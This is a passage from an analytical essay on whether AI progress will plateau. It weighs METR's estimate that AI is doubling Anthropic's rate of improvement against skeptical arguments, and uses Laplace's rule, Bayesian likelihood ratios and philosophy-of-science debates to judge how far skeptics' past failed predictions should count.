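In October 2026 Google DeepMind gave skeptics further support. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remain involved even though AI is taking over some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's index of capabilities had risen steadily, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help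 in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests acceleration rather than a plateau. A small team spent eleven weeks there studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

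The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks matches progress in wider abilities. METR also found that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

The three findings conflict less than they seem to. Owen and Bye tested whether a model could do a whole research project alone, while METR estimated how much faster people improve AI when they work with models. AI could double the pace of a laboratory of experts and still fail to invent a technique by itself. Google DeepMind is also a different company, and METR's estimate for all developers together is lower.

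If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If a share s of it used to come from better methods, and computing power grows no faster than before, then doubling the total means speeding up the improvement in methods by a factor of

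(1 + s)/s.

That is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two count equally, the contribution of work grows only with its square root, so getting results 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra also allows for the easiest ideas running out sooner, and estimates that it takes about 10 times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the help they get at about 12 times.

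Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, explains why such multiples can mislead when they are based on the amount of code. If half the work on a project isn't coding, and AI can't speed that half up, even instant coding only doubles how much gets finished. Much of the extra code may also go into testing more ideas without producing more good ones.

The more serious objection is that AI doing research may not have caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may just have benefited from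 reasoning models later than OpenAI did. Anthropic itself credited human research for the jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

METR agrees that other causes probably played a part in late 2025 but thinks AI explains most of the faster pace now. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts yet, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Progress over the next year should help to distinguish them. If Anthropic made a single late jump, its progress should continue at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas better models should speed up research further if AI is causing the faster pace. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this further speedup.

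The doubt about computing power for experiments comes from economics and is independent of the older skeptical programmes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling already rules out the strongest form of this doubt, that faster research work makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. He considers a weaker form plausible, in which experiments become the bottleneck somewhat later. His conclusion holds only if METR is right about what caused the doubling. The doubt about ideas is closer to the old claim that models merely recombine what they have read. The proofs of November 2026 have weakened this doubt, at least for work that a computer can check.

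Optimists also found the acceleration hard to predict. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much of it, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

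### Which argument forbids most?

The arguments in this section are ordered by how much they would rule out if they were true, not by how likely they are to be true.

| Argument | What it forbids | By when | Link to an older core |
|---|---|---|---|
| A method is missing | General AI from today's kind of language model, at any size | 2030 in LeCun's version, otherwise open | Strong for LeCun and Marcus, none for Sutton |
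| AI cannot speed up its own research enough | A lasting acceleration without faster growth in computing power | No date | Some for the doubt about ideas, none for the doubt about experiments |
| Chips, electricity and money | Training runs far above 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 2030 for the physical limits, no date for money | Close to slow adoption |
| Text runs out | Training sets that keep growing with new human text | 2026 to 2032 | None |
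| Diminishing returns | Equal gains from equal additions of computing power | Already true | None, since it comes from the scaling laws |

The missing-method argument rules out the most outcomes, but AI as a whole would not plateau if somebody found the method quickly, and Byrnes expects faster progress once it is found. The three arguments about inputs are better supported but rule out much less.

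The arguments about inputs and research pose a stronger challenge to optimists when combined. If computing power grows more slowly after 2030, developers will need better methods to keep up the pace of progress, and much of the extra research would have to come from AI. A skeptic who thinks that experiments will be the bottleneck can therefore predict that progress in capabilities will slow within a year or two of the slowdown in computing power. That prediction would be refuted if Anthropic kept up its current pace despite the slower growth in computing power.

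## How much should the record count against a plateau argument?

Skeptics have been wrong about chess, Go, pronouns and planning puzzles. That is a reason to give less weight to what they now say about a plateau, but it is hard to say how much less. The failures that people usually cite are not a fair sample of what skeptics predicted, and most of them concern particular tasks, whereas a plateau argument is about the general pace of progress.

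### Why the list looks worse than the record

People remember claims that failed badly better than claims that proved right. They still quote Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess, although he was describing the programs of the day. They rarely quote his correct 1992 forecast that the dream of building intelligence from handwritten facts would be over by the end of the century. Brooks was right that driverless taxis would not reach ten big American cities before 2025, but this is easy to overlook because it consisted of something not happening. The same bias works against optimists, since Simon's chess forecast and Hinton's advice about radiologists are much better known than the scaling laws' accurate predictions of loss.

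People have long cited refuted claims of impossibility as evidence against new ones. In 1895 the French physiologist Charles Richet defended science against critics who called it bankrupt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, he cited two researchers who had tried to isolate the colouring matter of blood and wrote in 1823 that they were almost certain "one will never be able to find it". Within forty years chemists had isolated it and named it haemoglobin. Richet concluded that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will never answer it. But some claims of impossibility have not been refuted. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since.

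A claim that machines will never do something also has a built-in disadvantage, because it covers every future machine. A single counterexample refutes such a universal claim, but no number of favourable cases verifies it, because the next case could still be a counterexample. Williamson's *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023) describes this asymmetry, which a naive reading of Popper turns into a whole philosophy of science.

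Suppose skeptics make 100 "never" claims, of which 90 are true. After fifty years, events may have refuted eight of the ten false claims, but they can't have confirmed any of the true ones, because there are always more years to come. Anyone who counts only the settled claims will find eight failures and no successes, though the skeptics were right nine times out of ten. When optimists say that machines will "eventually" do something, events can prove them right but never wrong, so a dispute between "never" and "eventually" can only be settled in the optimists' favour.

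Claims with dates avoid this problem, and most of Brooks's dated claims that have been settled came true. A plateau claim with a date can also come true, but it takes longer to confirm because a plateau has to last.

### Ten failures or three?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule in the eighteenth century for turning a record into a probability. If something has succeeded s times in n trials, the chance that it succeeds next time is

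(s + 1)/(n + 2).

If skeptics have made ten claims and all ten failed, the next one has a chance of 1/12, or about 8 percent.

The rule assumes that every claim has the same unknown chance p of being right, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before any results come in. Each failure makes high values of p less credible. After n failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

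It also assumes that the claims are independent once p is fixed, but claims that share a hard core are not. Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic and LeCun's about the moving table both relied on the idea that text leaves out too much of the world. Anyone who had seen GPT-3 add two-digit numbers already had a reason to doubt LeCun's claim, so its failure was less informative than the failure of a claim from an unrelated theory would have been. Claims can also fail together when one new model refutes several at once, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

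If ten failed claims amount to only three independent ones, Laplace's rule gives the next claim a 1/5 chance of being right. Adding successes that the list left out also raises the chance. With two such successes and ten independent failures, it is 3/14, or about 21 percent.

None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the probability of a plateau. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2, which is high for a bold claim. The rule also assumes that the next claim comes from the same population as the earlier ones, but a forecast about electricity supply has little in common with a claim about pronouns.

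### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule handles a different question, which is how far a particular person's warning should change someone's mind. It depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the warning is if a plateau is coming than if it isn't:

odds after the warning = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent chance of a plateau, then hears a warning from a commentator who warns in 90 percent of the cases where a plateau follows and 80 percent of the cases where none does. These numbers are made up to illustrate the method. In 100 such cases, 20 would lead to a plateau, and the commentator would warn in 18 of them. The commentator would also warn in 64 of the other 80. So 18 of the 82 warnings would be right, and hearing one raises the reader's estimate only to about 22 percent.

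A more selective commentator warns in 60 percent of the plateau cases and 10 percent of the others, giving 12 correct warnings and 8 false alarms. A warning therefore raises the estimated probability of a plateau to 60 percent. The selective commentator misses more plateaus, but each warning is far more useful.

| Commentator | Warns if a plateau is coming | Warns if not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
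|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns nearly always | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Always warns | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never silent |
| Warns at the wrong times | 60% | 80% | 16% | 33% |

A warning from someone who always predicts a plateau gives no information about whether one is coming, so the estimate stays at 20 percent. A warning is evidence against a plateau only if it comes from someone who warns more often when no plateau is coming, as in the last row, and a long list of false alarms does not by itself show that pattern. Likewise, a chief executive who promises rapid progress in every interview gives no information about whether it will happen.

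The calculation requires knowing how often skeptics warn of a plateau when none is coming and how often they warn before a real one. The failed warnings of the last decade are evidence only about the first rate, because neural networks have not yet had a long plateau in that period. The best evidence about the second is the stall in symbolic AI, which Dreyfus predicted in 1965. One episode is too little to estimate a rate from, but in that case a skeptic was right about the kind of claim now in dispute.

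Warnings from several people at once may not be much stronger evidence than a warning from one. Suppose a reader's estimate starts at 20 percent, and a warning from a selective commentator has a likelihood ratio of 6. One warning raises the estimate to 60 percent. If a second such commentator reached the same conclusion independently, the ratios multiply to 36 and the estimate rises to 90 percent. If the second is only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 60. A reader who counts ten failures from one hard core as a single failure should count ten new warnings from one hard core the same way.

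### Does it matter who saw the trouble coming?

Many plateau arguments point to flaws or slowdowns that have already appeared. Lakatos gave no credit for explaining what a theory's author already knew and had built the theory to fit. Philosophers call this accommodation, and they have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it is worth less than prediction. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions mainly impress "the ignorant vulgar", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a theory somebody proposes before seeing the data usually has other reasons behind it, and that those reasons, not the timing, make it more credible.

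The philosopher Patrick Maher gave the best-known example on the other side. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person's prediction for the hundredth toss far more, even though the two lists are identical.

Hudson (2006), in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, lets m be the chance, before any tosses, that a person has a reliable way of knowing how the coin will land. Copying down results gives no evidence of such a method, so the chance that the copier is right about the last toss is m + ½(1 − m). If one person in a million has a reliable method, this chance is barely over 50 percent. A guesser without one would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so someone who predicted all 99 correctly almost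 certainly has one.

Colin Howson and Allan Franklin, whose formulas Hudson adapts, denied that science works like this. They argued that anyone can examine a scientific theory, and that what it implies does not depend on when its author learned the facts. Hudson thinks their formulas support the opposite conclusion whenever people doubt that the theorist has a reliable method. That doubt is usually reasonable for AI forecasts, and few forecasters publish their methods in full.

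Howson and Peter Urbach, the student of Lakatos who had judged the IQ programmes, held that accommodated evidence normally supports a theory just as well as predicted evidence, but they allowed an exception for theories with adjustable parts. Suppose theories A and B each start with a 10 percent chance of being true. A predicts a result, while B has a setting that could take ten equally likely values, only one of which yields the result. The version of B with that setting therefore starts at 1 percent. If the result had a 20 percent chance of occurring, observing it multiplies both figures by five, which leaves A at 50 percent and the adjusted B at 5 percent. Hudson objects that this has little to do with prediction, because A's advantage comes from the starting probabilities. If B had been far more plausible to begin with, its adjusted version would have ended up more probable than A.

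The theory that language models lack something essential has an adjustable part, the missing element. At various times, critics have said it is symbols, a world model, planning or continual learning. Each version fits the flaws models had at the time, but a reader who gives the general theory a 20 percent probability has to divide that 20 percent among all the versions.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the danger is overfitting. Measurements contain random error, and a theory that follows them too closely will describe the error as well as the pattern. They suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when it fails to guard against this. One safeguard is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a theory gives to the data and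 subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. Anyone who can compute the scores of two theories doesn't need to know whether either theory came before the data, but successful prediction matters when the theories or the methods behind them are hidden.

A claim that progress is levelling off can be tested by comparing an S-curve with steady exponential growth. Exponential growth has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate, and the S-curve adds a third for the ceiling. Akaike's criterion therefore favours the S-curve only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable as exponential growth does. METR's results would seldom settle the question quickly, because its estimates for single models are so imprecise that two disappointing models in a row, or two impressive ones, could easily be noise.

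Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, argues that both sides should instead ask whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test. The result must fit the hypothesis, and the test must have been very likely to give a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. By this standard, using the same data to form a claim and support it is sometimes harmless. Someone who measures a table with a ruler and reports its length has fitted the claim to the data, but the ruler would have given a different reading if the table were longer. Someone who checks twenty unrelated pairs of variables and reports the one that looks connected has not run a severe test. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

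Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo's standard either condemns all such reuse of data or allows all of it. Mayo replied that the standard applies to the whole procedure, including how the researcher picked the hypothesis. On that reading, searching thousands of prompts for a few that fool a chatbot is a weak test of the claim that chatbots cannot reason, because the search would turn up failures in almost any system. The attack on the Go program KataGo was a much more severe test, because the attack could easily have failed.

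Accommodating known results may even have an advantage over predicting new ones. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that nobody can have faked data to support a hypothesis that did not exist yet. A researcher who has publicly predicted that models will fail has a motive to choose hard questions and mark them strictly, and a company that has predicted success has the opposite motive. Old results collected by people with no stake in the outcome are less open to this bias.

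The philosophers in this debate disagree less than their slogans suggest. Dellsén accepts that a successful prediction can be a sign of something else that makes a hypothesis credible, such as a reliable method, and few of the others now deny this. A skeptic's successful prediction therefore matters most when readers cannot check the argument for themselves. Anyone can check an estimate of the world's supply of text or electricity, so its credibility depends much less on its author's record.

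### Laudan's list of failed theories

Philosophers of science have argued at length about a similar inference. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed theories that were once successful but referred to things that don't exist, such as the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston and the ether. He guessed that for every successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find "half a dozen" that do not. Many readers took him to show that today's successful theories are probably false too. The same reasoning, applied to past skeptical claims, implies that today's plateau arguments will probably fail.

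One reply to Laudan is that he chose his examples. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, drew 40 at random, and found that about 72 percent were still accepted and 15 percent abandoned. His sources may have favoured theories that survived, but he did not pick the cases himself. A comparable study of AI skepticism would draw claims at random from old journals before anyone checked how they had turned out.

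Another reply concerns base rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and that all the true ones succeed, along with 5 percent of the false ones, which is 49. Most successful theories are then false, but success still raises the chance that a theory is true from 2 percent to 29 percent. The philosopher Peter Lewis concluded that Laudan's list might show only that true theories used to be rare.

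Base rates also matter when judging skeptics by their false alarms. Suppose that at any given time there is only a 2 percent chance that a plateau is about to begin. About 89 percent of the selective commentator's warnings, which have a likelihood ratio of 6, would then be false alarms. A reader who looked only at those false alarms would dismiss a useful forecaster.

*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi 2005) defends Laudan against Lewis by arguing that to say how often false theories succeed, one must also count the false theories that failed. Nobody knows what belongs in that pool, which could include every idea in every journal. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, cited in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* (Barnes 2022), make the related point that we do not know how often people propose true theories. Both problems apply to AI skeptics, because nobody has counted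 the times a critic could have warned of a plateau and chose not to, and nobody knows how often plateaus happen.

Saatsi also describes a fallacy that the philosopher Marc Lange found in arguments like Laudan's. A company's board has ten seats, and its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. A new member might expect to be replaced within months, but all 240 changes could have involved the same seat while the other nine members stayed throughout. Saatsi answers that Laudan was asking whether success is a reliable sign of truth, not which theories scientists will replace next. The warning still applies to anyone who wants to forecast replacements, which is how people use the record of AI skepticism. If most of the failed claims came from two or three hard cores, the long list is weak evidence against an argument that comes from none of them.

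A skeptic may also say that current arguments rest on better evidence than the old ones did. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach defended modern science this way. By his count, Laudan's examples date from a period that produced only about 5 percent of all scientific work, and scientists have abandoned hardly any of their best theories in the last 50 to 80 years. Brad Wray replied that someone could have said much the same in 1890 or 1950, before later upheavals. A plateau skeptic should expect a similar reply, since critics in 1965 and 2022 also thought their case was stronger than earlier ones. But the claim may be better justified at some times than at others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recommends weighing the evidence for a particular theory together with the record of theories in general, and this seems right for plateau arguments too.

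### Two plateau arguments compared

LeCun reuses a hard core with a poor record, the view that models learn too little about the physical world from text. Suppose a reader in 2022 gave that core a 20 percent chance of being right. If it was right, models had perhaps a 90 percent chance of failing LeCun's test of the moving table. If it was wrong, they had perhaps a 40 percent chance, since the models of the time might simply have been too weak. The models passed. In 100 such situations, they would pass in 2 of the 20 where the core is right and in 48 of the 80 where it is wrong. The core is right in only 2 of those 50 passes, so the reader's estimate should fall to 4 percent.

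GPT-3's success at addition should lower the estimate a little further, but not by another factor of six, because it tested much the same idea. The estimate would rise from 4 percent back to 20 if LeCun's forecast that language models will lose their central place by 2030 came true, and that outcome were six times as likely on his theory as on the alternatives. Until then, the record is a good reason to give his argument little weight, but a plateau remains possible because progress could slow for some cause that has nothing to do with text.

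The argument from electricity differs because it starts from measurements. It claims first that power will limit the growth of training runs after about 2030, and second that developers will not find better methods to make up for it. The failures of Dreyfus, Bender and Koller, or LeCun have no bearing on the first claim. The record of forecasts about other resources is a better guide. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and then fell for decades, but new drilling methods took it past the old record in 2018. Hubbert was right about the oil that people could extract with the methods of his time, and nothing replaced it for a long time.

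The record of AI skepticism counts against the second step. Since 2022 developers have got past two obstacles that worried informed people. They used filtered web pages when high-quality text seemed likely to run out, and turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when the gains from more text levelled off. Applied to two successes and no failures, Laplace's rule gives a 25 percent chance that they will fail next time. If the first step has a 70 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about an 18 percent chance of being right.

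That estimate may be too low. Filtered text allowed developers to keep enlarging their training runs, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning use a lot of computing power. A shortage of electricity would limit computing power directly, so those two successes are weaker evidence than they seem. If the chance of failing to find a substitute is a half instead of a quarter, the argument's chance of being right rises to 35 percent.
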